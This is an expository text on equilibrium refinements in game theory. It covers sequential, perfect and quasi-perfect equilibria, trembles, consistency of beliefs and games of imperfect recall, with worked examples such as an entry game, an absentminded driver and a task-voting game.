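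Player 1 has no reason to pick B, which gives 2 when A gives 3. So if player 2 has to move, player 2 might infer that player 1 picked C and reply X. Player 1, expecting X, should then pick A. But if A is the only rational choice, player 2 cannot explain having to move by assuming that player 1 is rational, because picking C against X is a mistake, just as picking B is. Player 2 then has no basis for inferring C, so the argument for X fails, and so does the argument for A. One might conclude that the game has no solution.

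Trembles provide the missing theory of mistakes by giving each action a minimum probability. Suppose the minimum is t for B, less than 2t for C, and small for the remaining actions. Player 1 plays B with probability t. Let c be the probability of C and y the probability that player 2 replies Y. Before play, player 2's expected payoff is c from planning X and 2t from planning Y.

If c were above 2t, player 2 would play X as often as possible, C would give player 1 almost nothing, and player 1 would reduce c to its minimum, which is below 2t. If c were below 2t, player 2 would favour Y, C would give player 1 almost 6, and player 1 would play C as often as possible, raising c above 2t. Neither case can hold in equilibrium, so c = 2t. Since this is above the minimum for c, player 1 must be indifferent between A and C, which requires 6y = 3, or y = 1/2.

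Suppose player 1 must play B and C with probability at least t each. In equilibrium, player 1 plays C by accident with probability t and on purpose with probability t. The deliberate part accounts for the natural objection that player 1 could pass off a deliberate choice of C as a slip. If player 1 played B and C only by accident, and equally often, player 2 would reply Y, and player 1 could profit by choosing C deliberately. Player 1 therefore chooses C deliberately just often enough to leave player 2 indifferent.

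When player 2 has to move, they assign B a probability of t/(t + 2t) = 1/3, regardless of t. In the limit, player 1 chooses A with certainty, player 2 mixes equally between X and Y, and player 2's beliefs are 1/3 on B and 2/3 on C. This is sequentially rational because X and Y each give player 2 an expected payoff of 2/3, while A and C each give player 1 an expected payoff of 3 and B gives 2.

A larger floor on C changes the limit. If the floor is 5t, player 1 cannot reduce c to 2t, so player 2 prefers X and player 1 keeps C at its floor. Player 2 then believes B was played with probability t/(t + 5t) = 1/6, and in the limit she plays X with certainty. If the floor is exactly 2t, the limit of y can be anything from 0 to 1/2.

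The game therefore has a continuum of sequential equilibria, and player 1 picks A in all of them. Player 2's reply to a surprise depends on which slips are more likely, which the payoffs limit but don't fully determine. A belief that assigns B a probability above 1/3 is consistent, since some pattern of slips produces it, but player 2 would then reply Y and player 1 would no longer pick A.

### What goes wrong without each condition

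Trembles need to be widespread enough for play to reach every information set. If only the incumbent trembles in the entry game, play may never reach the incumbent's decision, and the empty threat survives. Setting a minimum probability for every action is a simple way to prevent this, but it isn't always necessary. In the game with A, B and C, a minimum on B alone would be enough for player 1, who then chooses to play C with probability 2t.

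The floors must also go to zero. If the incumbent's floor on Fight stayed at 0.1 while the others shrank, the incumbent would still fight one entry in ten in the limit. That is the best it can do in the perturbed games, but in the original game it would do better by accommodating every time.

A limit of perturbed equilibria can fail to be a sequential equilibrium even if the floors, measured before play, vanish. Take the version of van Damme's game in which player 1 can accept a sure 2 or go on, after which both players choose simultaneously, and let x = 3. Before play, nature makes player 1 follow the plan "go on, then Bottom" with probability 3ε and "go on, then Top" with probability ε. Both probabilities vanish, but once player 1 has gone on, Bottom has probability 3/4 however small ε is. Right is then worth 2.25 to player 2 and Left only 1, so player 2 picks Right, and player 1 takes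 the 2 when free to choose. The limit is not even subgame perfect. Dilmé proves that floors on complete plans ensure optimal play only at the information sets that a player's own plan allows play to reach, and player 1's plan here is to take the 2 immediately.

Different players' slips have to be independent. In the game with Stay and Move, suppose everyone who stays gets 1, while a player who moves gets 2 if player 3 responds with Left and 0 if player 3 responds with Right. Player 3 does better with Left if one player moved and with Right if both did. When the slips are independent, player 3 is nearly certain that only one player moved and responds with Left. The other two then prefer to move, so the equilibrium in which both stay is not a limit of perturbed equilibria. But suppose a single lottery makes both players move with probability ε, while separate slips have probability ε². Player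 3 then thinks that both moved and responds with Right, so the other two prefer to stay. The equilibrium in which both stay is now a limit of perturbed equilibria, but it is not a sequential equilibrium, because it depends on a belief that no consistent assessment contains.

Van Damme notes a related gap in games where everyone moves once. A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy is never worse and sometimes better. With two players, every equilibrium that avoids such strategies is perfect. This can fail with three or more players, because a strategy that is a best reply only to correlated mistakes can still be undominated.

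The proof also relied on the game being finite, both to extract a convergent subsequence and to give every action a positive minimum probability. With a continuum of actions, no lottery can give every action positive probability, and van Damme gives a signalling game with continuous payoffs that has no sequential equilibrium.

### Players who forget

In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, Halpern and Pass (2022) think perfect recall is an unreasonable assumption in practice. Most people in the middle of a bridge game cannot remember the complete bidding. But the theorem fails without perfect recall, as they show with a one-player game from Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein.

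Nature goes left or right with equal probability. The player sees which, and either stops for a payoff of 2 or continues. A player who continues forgets what nature did and has to guess. If nature went left, guessing left gives 3 and guessing right gives −6. If nature went right, guessing right gives 4 and guessing left gives −2. The best plan is to stop after left, and to continue after right and guess right, for an average payoff of (2 + 4)/2 = 3.

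After nature moves left, though, the player prefers to continue and guess left, which yields 3 instead of 2. After nature moves right, the player prefers to continue and guess right. The player guesses at the same information set in both cases, so no strategy is optimal after both moves, and the game has no sequential equilibrium in Kreps and Wilson's sense. However, the plan worth 3 is a perfect equilibrium.

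The proof fails where it equates a gain of g at h with a gain of P(h) × g before play. Switching to "continue and guess left" gains 1 when nature goes left, which happens half the time. But it also changes the guess when nature goes right, which lowers the payoff there from 4 to −2. Overall, the switch lowers the expected payoff by 2.5.

Piccione and Rubinstein's other example is an absentminded driver who wants the second exit from a highway, worth 4. The first exit is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 1. The driver cannot tell the exits apart or remember having passed one. Exiting with probability p each time gives

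4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 2p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 1/3. A driver with this plan always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three. On arriving at an exit, the driver might therefore put probability 3/5 on its being the first. With that belief the best p is 2/3, so the driver wants to abandon the plan at the moment of carrying it out. Perfect recall excludes this case too, since a single play of the game passes through the same information set twice.

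Halpern and Pass restore the theorem by changing which switches count. Their player commits to a strategy before play and wants it to be optimal even at information sets the player did not expect to reach. A switch at an information set h may change behaviour only at h and at information sets that lie entirely after h. In the guessing game, the guess does not lie entirely after "left", so a player who sees nature go left cannot revise the guess. For the driver, they measure the payoff of a switch from the first exit, and by that measure p = 1/3 is still best.

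Every perfect equilibrium passes this test, by a limit argument much like the one above. However, the test is too lenient, because it also accepts the plan to continue after left, stop after right and guess left. That plan has an expected payoff of only 2.5 at the start, so it isn't a Nash equilibrium. Halpern and Pass therefore let the player change actions at several information sets at once. Every node where the player guesses follows a node in "left" or "right", so the inferior plan fails the revised test. Every finite game has a sequential equilibrium in this sense, and with perfect recall the definition agrees with Kreps and Wilson's. The one-deviation principle fails under this definition, because changing any single action in the inferior plan lowers its expected payoff.

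Halpern and Pass also model a driver who occasionally gets a chance to reconsider and remembers reconsidering. As these chances become rare, the optimal strategy approaches exiting with probability 1/3 normally and 2/3 when reconsidering. They see no inconsistency between these probabilities, because the chance to reconsider puts the driver in a different information set with different beliefs.

### Optimal before play is not enough

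The theorem also relies on players optimising exactly in the perturbed games. In the entry game, a fixed tolerance for small losses, measured before play, could make the empty threat a limit again, and so can a tolerance that vanishes with the tremble. If the entrant enters by mistake with probability ε, planning to fight lowers the incumbent's expected payoff before play by only 2ε. If players may pass up any gain of 3ε or less, then (Out, Fight) is an approximate equilibrium of the perturbed game for every ε, and its limit is the empty threat.

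The reason is that, by the formula from the proof, a gain of g at h is worth P_n(h) × g before play, so a tolerance of δ before play permits a loss of up to δ/P_n(h) once play has reached h. In the entry game, the permitted loss is 3ε/ε = 3, more than the 2 that the incumbent loses by fighting. A tolerance of ε² would permit a loss of only ε after entry, so the threat to fight would fail for small ε. In general, the limit is a sequential equilibrium if δ/P_n(h) goes to zero at every information set. If play reaches an information set only after three independent slips, each with a probability of about ε, the tolerance has to shrink faster than ε³.

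If the tolerance applies at each information set instead, given the beliefs there, it can shrink arbitrarily slowly. The inequality in the proof then holds up to an error δ_n, which vanishes in the limit along with the trembles. Sequential equilibrium therefore does not require exact optimality in the perturbed games. According to van Damme, perfect equilibrium requires optimal play on the way to the limit, while sequential equilibrium requires it only at the limit.

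## Can every sequential equilibrium be reached by trembles?

Every perfect equilibrium is sequential, but some sequential equilibria are not limits of exact equilibria along any sequence of trembles. The simplest examples have no off-path information sets. Bonanno (2015) gives a game in which player 1 chooses between A and B while player 2 simultaneously chooses between C and D. Both (A, D) and (B, C) are Nash equilibria, even though D is better than C for player 2 against A and just as good against B.

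The entry game has the same structure if the two firms choose at the same time, so that the incumbent picks Fight or Accommodate without knowing whether the entrant has come in. (Out, Fight) is still a Nash equilibrium and is now also sequential. The incumbent's information set has two points, one after Out and one after Enter, and play always reaches it. By Bayes' rule, the incumbent is therefore certain that the entrant stayed out. Fight and Accommodate then both yield 2, so fighting is optimal.

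But any chance of entry breaks the tie. If the entrant enters by mistake with probability t, the incumbent's expected payoff is 2t lower from Fight than from Accommodate. In every perturbed game, the incumbent therefore plays Fight with only the minimum allowed probability, so (Out, Fight) is not perfect. This holds for any choice of trembles, because every fully mixed strategy for the entrant gives entry positive probability.

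The same thing can happen in any game where all players move once, at the same time. Play reaches every information set, so Bayes' rule determines all beliefs, and every Nash equilibrium is sequential. Sequential equilibrium therefore does not rule out weakly dominated strategies such as Fight in these games, though Bonanno notes that many game theorists consider it irrational to choose such strategies.

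When the incumbent learns of entry, fighting lowers its payoff by 2 at that point, however small t is. In the simultaneous game, fighting lowers its expected payoff at its information set by only 2t, which vanishes with the tremble. If we allow for losses that vanish in this way, trembles do reach every sequential equilibrium.

### Changing the payoffs slightly

One way to allow for them is to perturb the payoffs along with the actions. Suppose the incumbent gets 2 + δ instead of 2 when the entrant stays out and the incumbent has chosen Fight. Fighting is then optimal if δ(1 − t) is at least 2t, or

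δ ≥ 2t / (1 − t).

With a 1% chance of entry, a bonus of about 0.0202 is enough, and with a 0.1% chance, about 0.002 is enough. The bonus goes to zero as t goes to zero. (Out, Fight) is therefore a limit of exact equilibria, but of games whose payoffs differ slightly from the original ones.

Kreps and Wilson proved that trembles can reach every sequential equilibrium if payoffs may be perturbed too. Pimienta and Shen (2010), in *On the Equivalence between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, restate the result. A profile s is the strategy part of a sequential equilibrium if and only if there are fully mixed profiles s¹, s², … converging to s and payoffs u¹, u², … converging to the true payoffs u, such that every action that s uses is optimal at its information set against sⁿ under the payoffs uⁿ. If uⁿ must equal u for every n, the same condition gives exactly Selten's perfect equilibria.

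One direction of the proof uses the earlier limit argument, because conditional payoffs vary continuously with the payoffs at the end points as well as with strategies and beliefs. The other direction starts with a sequential equilibrium and the fully mixed profiles that make it consistent. The actions the equilibrium uses are optimal in the limit, so late in the sequence their payoffs fall only slightly short of the best available. Adding the shortfall to the player's payoff at every end point that follows the action makes up the difference.

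The analyst awards these bonuses at each player's last information sets first, then works back towards the root. A bonus for an earlier action doesn't affect the comparisons at that player's later sets because, under perfect recall, either all the nodes in a later set follow the action or none do. The bonus therefore raises all the payoffs there equally or leaves them unchanged. Bonuses for later actions change the comparisons at earlier sets only slightly. Since the game has finitely many information sets, the total change in payoffs vanishes in the limit.

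In Lawrence Blume and William Zame's (1994) version of the result, sequential equilibria are the limits of Nash equilibria of perturbed games, as the minimum probabilities on actions and the changes in payoffs shrink to zero. Pimienta and Shen use similar payoff bonuses to prove a version for quasi-perfect equilibrium, a variant in which players allow for other players' future mistakes but not their own.

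The method also works off the equilibrium path. Take the version of van Damme's game in which player 2 learns only that player 1 turned down the sure 2, and let x = 1. Left gives player 2 a payoff of 1 after either Top or Bottom, while Right gives 0 after Top and 1 after Bottom, so Right is optimal only if player 2 is certain of Bottom. That belief is consistent, because player 1 might tremble to Bottom with probability t and to Top with probability t², as t goes to 0. (Take, Right) is then a sequential equilibrium, but it isn't perfect, because any positive probability of Top makes Left strictly better.

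*The algebraic geometry of perfect and sequential equilibrium* (Luo, Qian and Sun, 2020) analyses a game with this structure and the same pair of slips. It raises the payoff that corresponds to x from 1 to 1 + 2t. The same change in van Damme's game makes Right worth (1 + 2t)/(1 + t), more than the 1 from Left, so Right is optimal at every step towards the limit.

### Letting players fall slightly short

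Instead of changing the payoffs, the analyst can let players make small errors in optimising. Dilmé's 2024 paper defines a sequential ε-equilibrium of a perturbed game. If η(a) is the floor for action a, then a permitted profile σ qualifies when

σ(a) > η(a) only if u(a | σ) ≥ u(a′ | σ) − ε for every alternative a′ at the same information set.

Here u(a | σ) is the player's expected payoff from a once play has reached the information set. So a player may choose an action more often than the floor requires only if its expected payoff is within ε of the best available. No separate belief system is needed, because the floors ensure that play reaches every information set with positive probability.

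Dilmé proves that an outcome comes from a sequential equilibrium if and only if it is the limit of outcomes of sequential ε-equilibria of the perturbed games along some sequence of floors and tolerances that go to zero. If the tolerances must all be zero, the condition describes the outcomes of perfect equilibria.

The payoff version and the tolerance version are equivalent. If no payoff changes by more than δ, the difference between two actions' expected payoffs changes by at most 2δ, so an action that is optimal after the change was within 2δ of optimal before it. Conversely, the bonuses make nearly optimal actions optimal. In the simultaneous entry game, the incumbent can fight if the tolerance is 2t.

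*A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* uses separate parameters for the size of the trembles, ε, and the tolerance for suboptimal actions, γ. In an ε-perfect γ-sequential equilibrium, every action has positive probability, but an action that is worse than some alternative by more than γ has probability at most ε. First ε goes to zero with γ fixed, and then γ goes to zero. The limits of this procedure are exactly the sequential equilibria. The paper also uses the procedure to prove from Kakutani's theorem that a sequential equilibrium exists, without relying on Selten's result for perfect equilibrium.

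The order of the two limits matters. In the simultaneous entry game, suppose the tolerance γ is held at 0.01 while the floors go to zero. Once the chance of entry is below 0.005, fighting lowers the incumbent's expected payoff by less than γ, so the incumbent may fight with any probability. The same happens for every positive γ, so (Out, Fight) survives. If the tolerance instead goes to zero first, with the floors fixed, the incumbent must optimise exactly in each perturbed game, and letting the floors vanish afterwards gives only perfect equilibria.

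### Nearly optimal actions and nearly optimal averages

Myerson and Reny (2020), in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games*, characterize the strategy profiles of sequential equilibria without using floors or beliefs. They call a profile a conditional ε-equilibrium if no player, after observing any positive-probability event, could gain more than ε by changing strategy from there on. In finite games where all of nature's moves have positive probability, a profile belongs to a sequential equilibrium exactly when, for every ε > 0, there are fully mixed conditional ε-equilibria arbitrarily close to it. They remark that this is not hard to see, although they had not seen anyone point it out.

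This version doesn't force players to make mistakes, but they may choose to give bad actions a small probability, because the tolerance covers the loss. Suppose an action yields 2 less than the best action. Playing it with probability 0.01 lowers the player's expected payoff by only 0.02, so a conditional ε-equilibrium with a tolerance of 0.05 permits it. A sequential ε-equilibrium with the same tolerance does not, unless the action's minimum probability is already 0.01. This is because Dilmé's condition applies to each action separately, whereas Myerson and Reny's applies only to the average over the actions in a player's strategy.

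Small probabilities of bad actions hardly affect expected payoffs at the start of the game, but they can determine what other players believe after an unexpected move. In van Damme's game with x = 3, suppose the minimum probabilities are 0.003 for Top and 0.001 for Bottom, and player 2 intends to play Right. Player 1 then gets 2 from Take, about 1 from Top and 0 from Bottom. If each action has to be nearly optimal, player 1 plays Top and Bottom with only their minimum probabilities, so player 2 assigns Top a probability of 3/4 and prefers Left. This pattern of trembles therefore does not lead to (Take, Right).

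If player 1's strategy only has to be nearly optimal on average, player 1 may play Bottom with probability 0.009 instead of 0.001. The average loss is then 0.003 × 1 + 0.009 × 2 = 0.021. Player 2 assigns Top a probability of 1/4, so Right is worth 2.25 and Left is worth 1. If the floors and the probabilities of Top and Bottom shrink in proportion, player 1's loss vanishes and player 2's beliefs stay the same. So (Take, Right) is a limit of conditional ε-equilibria, even though Left is better for player 2 at the floor probabilities.

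The two conditions still yield the same sequential equilibria, because an equilibrium needs only one suitable pattern of trembles, and the floors could equally well have made Bottom the more likely slip. The conditions differ when an outcome must be robust to every pattern. Dilmé observes that the action-by-action condition then excludes many further outcomes, but the average condition excludes none, because players can always outweigh the floors with small deliberate deviations.

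Even the action-by-action condition excludes no Nash equilibrium in a game where all players move once, at the same time. Dilmé cites a proof by Jackson, Rodriguez-Barraquer and Tan (2012) that every Nash equilibrium of such a game is a limit of sequential ε-equilibria for every pattern of vanishing trembles. Small trembles only slightly change the payoffs that players compare, and the changes fall within the tolerance ε.

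### How often do the two concepts differ?

Perfect and sequential equilibrium can differ only when actions tie. An action that is strictly better than its alternatives in the limit is also strictly better late in the sequence of trembles. If two actions tie in the limit, the one that the equilibrium doesn't use may be better along the sequence. *From Sequential Equilibrium to Perfect Equilibrium* (Jinushi, 2023) shows that a sequential equilibrium is perfect if and only if some sequence of fully mixed profiles meets three conditions: it converges to the equilibrium, its beliefs support the equilibrium in the limit, and equilibrium play does at least as well along the sequence as every alternative that ties with it in the limit.

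In the simultaneous entry game, every tremble makes Fight strictly worse than the alternative, so (Out, Fight) is not perfect. An equilibrium in which players randomise also has ties, but it may still be perfect. In the game where player 1 picks A, B or C, player 2 mixes equally between X and Y. Trembles that make C exactly twice as likely as B keep player 2 indifferent as they shrink to zero, so that equilibrium is perfect.

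The ties that let a sequential equilibrium fail to be perfect usually disappear when payoffs change slightly. Suppose again that the incumbent gets 2 + δ from (Out, Fight). If δ is positive, fighting is strictly better when the entrant stays out, and (Out, Fight) is both sequential and perfect. If δ is negative, (Out, Fight) isn't a Nash equilibrium. It is sequential but not perfect only when δ is exactly zero. Likewise, in the version of van Damme's game with x, (Take, Right) is sequential but not perfect only at x = 1.

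Kreps and Wilson showed that, in any given tree and for almost all payoffs, almost all sequential equilibria are perfect. They also showed that the sets of sequential and perfect equilibria can differ only at payoffs where perfect equilibria of nearby games converge to a limit that is not perfect, as happens with (Take, Right) when x falls to 1. Blume and Zame then proved that the two sets are identical for almost all payoffs. Pimienta and Shen extended this to quasi-perfect equilibrium, which Hillas and coauthors had already done by another method in an earlier manuscript. All three concepts coincide except on a closed set of payoffs with a lower dimension than the space of all payoffs.

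Blume and Zame's proof has a simple picture behind it. For the simultaneous entry game, put the bonus δ on the horizontal axis and the chance of entry t on the vertical axis. Fighting is optimal in the region where

t ≤ δ / (2 + δ).

This region lies to the right of the vertical axis and narrows to a point at the origin. Perfect equilibrium requires a path through the region that goes straight down to t = 0 with δ fixed, while sequential equilibrium allows δ to change along the path. At δ = 0, a path can reach the origin from the right but not from directly above. Both kinds of path exist at every positive δ, and neither exists at any negative δ.

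In a general game, the picture has a dimension for every payoff and every action probability. Expected payoffs are polynomials in these quantities, so finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities define the set of perturbed equilibria. Because the set has this form, called semi-algebraic, the two kinds of path can lead to different limits only for a lower-dimensional set of payoffs. Without the polynomial structure, these exceptional payoffs could make up a positive fraction of all payoffs.

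Luo and colleagues extend the argument to two solution concepts that allow players to be wrong about each other's play. In rationalizability, players respond optimally to their beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are correct. In self-confirming equilibrium, beliefs have to be right only about what players observe.

These results are less reassuring for applied work, because economists often build ties into their models. Common sources listed by Dilmé include signals that don't affect payoffs, preferences in which money enters one for one, convenient functional forms and constant discount factors. If messages don't directly affect payoffs, for example, the sender gets the same payoff from any two messages that get the same response. Varying every end point's payoff independently would remove the tie, but it would also make payoffs depend directly on the message, which changes the situation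 the economist wanted to study.

Auctions have similar ties. Suppose the higher of two sealed bids wins and the winner pays the other bid. Ann values the object at $10 and Bob values it at $6. If Ann bids 0 and Bob bids 12, Bob gets the object for nothing, and Ann could win only by paying $12. These bids form a Nash equilibrium, which is sequential because the bidders move simultaneously. It is not perfect, since Ann would rather bid 10 than 0 if Bob might slip and bid 3. Slightly changing the bidders' valuations would not break the tie between Ann's losing bids, since they all give her zero. Supporting this equilibrium with perturbed payoffs would require paying Ann a little extra for losing with a low bid, and nothing in the auction corresponds to such a payment.

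### An easier test with an obscure condition

Kreps and Wilson preferred the weaker concept partly because they considered it "vastly easier to verify" that an equilibrium is sequential than that it is perfect. To show that an equilibrium is perfect, the analyst has to find trembles against which it is exactly optimal at every step. For a sequential equilibrium, the trembles only have to generate the beliefs, and the analyst can then check optimality once, at the limit. In the game with A, B and C, slips to B and C with probabilities t and 2t + t² give the right beliefs in the limit, but they can't be used to prove directly that the equilibrium is perfect, because player 2 strictly prefers X at every step.

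Kreps and Wilson adopted consistency "with some doubts of our own". Bonanno quotes the textbook authors Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who call consistency "a rather opaque technical assumption". They object that the definition refers to limits of sequences, and it isn't clear what reasoning would lead a surprised player to beliefs with that property.

Another objection is that using a single sequence of trembles for all players makes everyone explain a surprise in the same way. Luo and colleagues quote Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, who ask why players should share a theory of events that are supposed to have probability zero. The usual defence is that equilibrium already assumes common beliefs about strategies, but Fudenberg and Tirole are not sure this is convincing.

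Myerson and Reny's characterisation partly addresses the first complaint. It replaces consistency with ordinary conditional probabilities in a nearby profile where nothing has zero probability, which is easier to interpret. It does not address Fudenberg and Tirole's objection, because all the players still compute their probabilities from the same nearby profile.

Consistency can also be hard to check. One suitable sequence is enough to show that an assessment is consistent, but showing that it is inconsistent requires ruling out every sequence. The usual approach is to find a restriction on probability ratios that holds for every sequence. Suppose player 1 deviates to b or c, and player 2, who can't tell which, may pass the move to player 3, who can't tell either. The probability that player 2 passes cancels in Bayes' rule, so players 2 and 3 must have the same beliefs about whether player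 1 chose b or c. An assessment is therefore inconsistent if player 2 considers b and c equally likely but player 3 considers c twice as likely as b. Bonanno uses the same method to show that a more complicated assessment is inconsistent.

Finding even one sequence of trembles can take a lot of work in a large game. Watson (2023), in *Partially Constructed Sequential Equilibrium (Note)*, needed a shortcut for a model of contracting in which every pair of n players exchanges private messages in each of 2n − 1 stages. He gives conditions under which an analyst can specify strategies and beliefs at some information sets and ignore the rest. The specified strategies must be optimal whatever players do at the other sets, and nothing players do there may change the specified beliefs.

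One of Watson's examples shows how to protect those beliefs. Player 1 is supposed to choose c, but slips to a with probability 1/k and to b with probability 1/k², with k growing without limit. The analyst wants player 3 to conclude after a surprise that player 1 chose a. But b leads to player 3's information set if player 2 then plays x, while a leads there only if player 2 plays something else. If player 2's other actions have probability 1/k² each, the route through a has probability of order 1/k³ and the route through b has probability of order 1/k², so player 3 becomes convinced that player 1 chose b.

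Watson solves this by making the floors at the ignored information sets shrink more slowly than the trembles at the specified ones. With a floor of 1/√k on player 2's actions, the route through a has probability at least 1/k^1.5, and the routes through b have probability at most 1/k². At k = 100, the route through a is at least ten times as likely, and the ratio grows with k. A standard existence theorem then guarantees that equilibrium behaviour exists at the ignored sets, so the analyst need not work it out.

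## Should players allow for their own future mistakes?

Selten's minimum probabilities for each action apply to a player's own later moves as well as to everyone else's. A player choosing an action now must therefore allow for their own later mistakes, and this can change which action is best.

The distrust comes from the agent normal form, which Selten used to prove that perfect equilibria exist. Each of a player's agents takes behaviour at every other information set as given, including mistakes. An early agent therefore treats a later agent of the same player as it would another player who has the same interests and sometimes makes mistakes.

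Van Damme gives a small game in which this matters. Player 1 chooses L or R. After L, player 2 ends the game with l2 or r2. After R, player 1 moves again and ends the game with l1 or r1. The payoffs are as follows, with player 1's first.

| | Player 2 plans l2 | Player 2 plans r2 |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| R, then l1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| R, then r1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 can guarantee a payoff of 1 by choosing R and then l1. In a perturbed game, though, player 1 slips to r1 after R with probability α, and player 2 slips to r2 after L with probability β. At the first move, L gives player 1 an expected payoff of 1 − β, and R gives 1 − α. If α is 0.02 and β is 0.01, L is better, by 0.99 to 0.98, so player 1 chooses it as often as possible. The same holds if both slips become a thousand times rarer. The profile in which player 1 chooses L is therefore a perfect equilibrium, and player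 2 gets 2 in it instead of 1, only because player 1 considers their own slip more likely than player 2's.

In the limit nobody slips, but player 1 still chooses L. This choice is weakly dominated, since "R, then l1" gives 1 whatever player 2 does, while L gives 1 or 0. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy weakly dominates it. Normal-form perfect equilibrium guarantees admissibility, but perfect equilibrium in the tree does not. With floors on complete plans, player 1 can compare L with the whole plan "R, then l1", which gives exactly 1, while L gives 1 − β.

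The example works only if L and the safe plan tie, and Pimienta and Shen count it as an exceptional case that does not arise with generic payoffs.

### Trusting yourself but not others

Van Damme's remedy, from *A relation between perfect equilibria in extensive form games and proper equilibria* (1984), is quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which players allow for others' mistakes but not for their own future ones.

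As with perfect equilibrium, the definition uses fully mixed profiles b¹, b², … that converge to the equilibrium b. At an information set h of player i, let

W_n(a | h) is player i's highest expected payoff after reaching h and choosing a, if the others follow bⁿ and player i can choose any plan for the rest of the game.

The profile b is quasi-perfect if, for some such sequence, W_n(a | h) ≥ W_n(a′ | h) for every n, every information set h, every action a that b uses at h, and every alternative a′. In perfect equilibrium, the payoffs to a and a′ are calculated with player i following bⁿ afterwards, mistakes included. In van Damme's game, W_n is 1 for R and 1 − β for L, so a quasi-perfect equilibrium can use only R.

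Player i's own slips still allow play to reach information sets that player i's plan would avoid, and they still affect what the other players believe.

Every quasi-perfect equilibrium is admissible. A player whose action at each information set belongs to some best continuation follows a best plan overall, so the equilibrium strategy is a best reply to the others' behaviour in every bⁿ. That behaviour gives every combination of opponents' plans positive probability. A weakly dominated strategy never does better than its dominator and does strictly worse against some combination, so it cannot be a best reply. The same argument works from any information set onwards, which establishes a stronger property that Govindan and Wilson (2006) call conditional admissibility in *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria*. Quasi-perfect equilibria are also sequential.

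Whether quasi-perfection is an improvement depends on what the trembles represent. If they are real accidents, a player who might have one is right to choose L, which gives 0.99 when R gives 0.98. The objection that L is weakly dominated assumes that player 1 can carry out "R, then l1", which a player prone to accidents can't count on. If trembles instead represent slight doubt about what other players will do, a player has no reason to doubt their own plans too. This interpretation seems to better fit a theory of fully rational players, where mistakes serve only to test an equilibrium.

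### A vote on who should act

Van Damme's game has another perfect equilibrium, in which player 1 chooses R, so one could keep perfect equilibrium and discard the equilibria that use dominated strategies. Mertens (1995), in *Two examples of strategic equilibrium*, showed that this doesn't always work. He found a two-person game in which each player has a dominant strategy, yet the equilibrium in dominant strategies is not perfect in the tree.

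In a simple version of the game, two players vote secretly on which of them should perform an easy task. Both get 1 if someone performs it correctly and 0 if not. If both vote for the same player, that player does it. If each votes for themselves, a coin toss decides, and the chosen player doesn't learn that there was a toss. If each votes for the other, a third party performs the task with no risk of error.

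Suppose player 1 botches the task with probability α and player 2 with probability β. The probability of failure is then as follows.

| | Player 2 votes for player 1 | Player 2 votes for player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 votes for player 1 | α | (α + β)/2 |
| Player 1 votes for player 2 | 0 | β |

If α is at least as large as β, player 1 does better by voting for player 2. This lowers the chance of failure from α to 0 in the left column and does not raise it in the right column, and trembles give both columns positive probability. By the same reasoning, player 2 does better by voting for player 1 if β is at least as large as α. At least one of these conditions must hold, so in every perfect equilibrium at least one player votes for the other with certainty.

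When players compare complete plans, one who plans to vote for themselves and then perform the task correctly treats their own error rate as zero. For player 1, the top row becomes 0 and β/2, while the bottom row is 0 and β. This plan is never worse than voting for player 2, and it is better if player 2 might vote for themselves and then perform the task incorrectly. It also weakly dominates voting for oneself and performing the task incorrectly. The only admissible equilibrium is therefore for both players to follow this plan, which is also the only normal-form perfect equilibrium and the only quasi-perfect one. The tree and the normal form have no perfect equilibria in common.

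This happens because everyone in a perturbed game works with the same slip probabilities. For both players to vote for themselves, each would have to be less likely to slip than the other, which is impossible under a single set of probabilities. Quasi-perfect equilibrium allows both to do so because each player treats only the other's errors as possible. The conflict doesn't affect payoffs in this version of the game, since all these equilibria end with the task done correctly.

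*Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (Blume and Meier, 2019) quotes Mertens's remark that "by some irony of terminology" quasi-perfect equilibrium seems far superior to perfect equilibrium. Mertens was also annoyed by the common belief that perfect equilibria, unlike sequential ones, avoid dominated choices. John Harsanyi and Selten had repeated it in print, citing Elon Kohlberg and Mertens, and Mertens wrote that all four "should have known better".

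Govindan and Wilson based equilibrium selection on quasi-perfection, aiming to derive stable sets from simple principles. In Kohlberg and Mertens's original definition, a set of equilibria is stable if every perturbed game with small enough trembles has an equilibrium close to the set. Govindan and Wilson proved in 2006 that a selection rule always picks stable sets if it meets two conditions. Adding a mixed strategy to the game as a new pure strategy must make no difference to the selection, and every way of perturbing the players' strategies must lead to some quasi-perfect equilibrium in the selected set.

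Govindan and Wilson (2012), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection for Generic Two‐Player Games*, needed just one equilibrium in each selected set to be quasi-perfect. They also required admissibility and that embedding the game in a larger one not change the solution if the original players' strategies and payoffs stay the same. For two players and generic payoffs, these conditions again lead to stable sets, this time under Mertens's stricter definition.

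Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, extended the approach to any number of players. They would have preferred to require only a sequential equilibrium, which they consider the mildest way to express backward induction, but their proof needs quasi-perfection. Generic equivalence doesn't remove this need, because the proof embeds the original game in larger games whose payoffs may not be generic. They also couldn't require a perfect equilibrium of the tree, because Mertens's stable sets would fail that requirement in games like the voting game.

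### Floors on sequences of moves

The definition of quasi-perfect equilibrium uses fully mixed profiles but no perturbed games. For a long time nobody knew which perturbed games would produce exactly the quasi-perfect equilibria as limits of their equilibria. Gatti, Gilli and Marchesi found them in *A Characterization of Quasi-Perfect Equilibria* by setting minimum probabilities for sequences of moves.

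A sequence in this sense is an ordered list of one player's own moves on the way to some point in the tree. In van Damme's game, player 1's sequences are L, R, (R, l1) and (R, r1), along with the empty sequence. Let r(s) be the product of the probabilities with which the player chooses the moves in s. Then r(R) = r(R, l1) + r(R, r1), and similarly for any sequence that the player can extend. In the perturbed game with parameter ε, each player must satisfy

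r(s) ≥ ℓ(ε, s) for every sequence s.

The floors ℓ(ε, s) go to zero with ε, except that the empty sequence always has probability 1. If adding a move c to s gives the longer sequence sc, the floors must also satisfy

ℓ(ε, sc) / ℓ(ε, s) → 0.

So the tremble on a longer sequence vanishes faster than the tremble on the sequence it extends.

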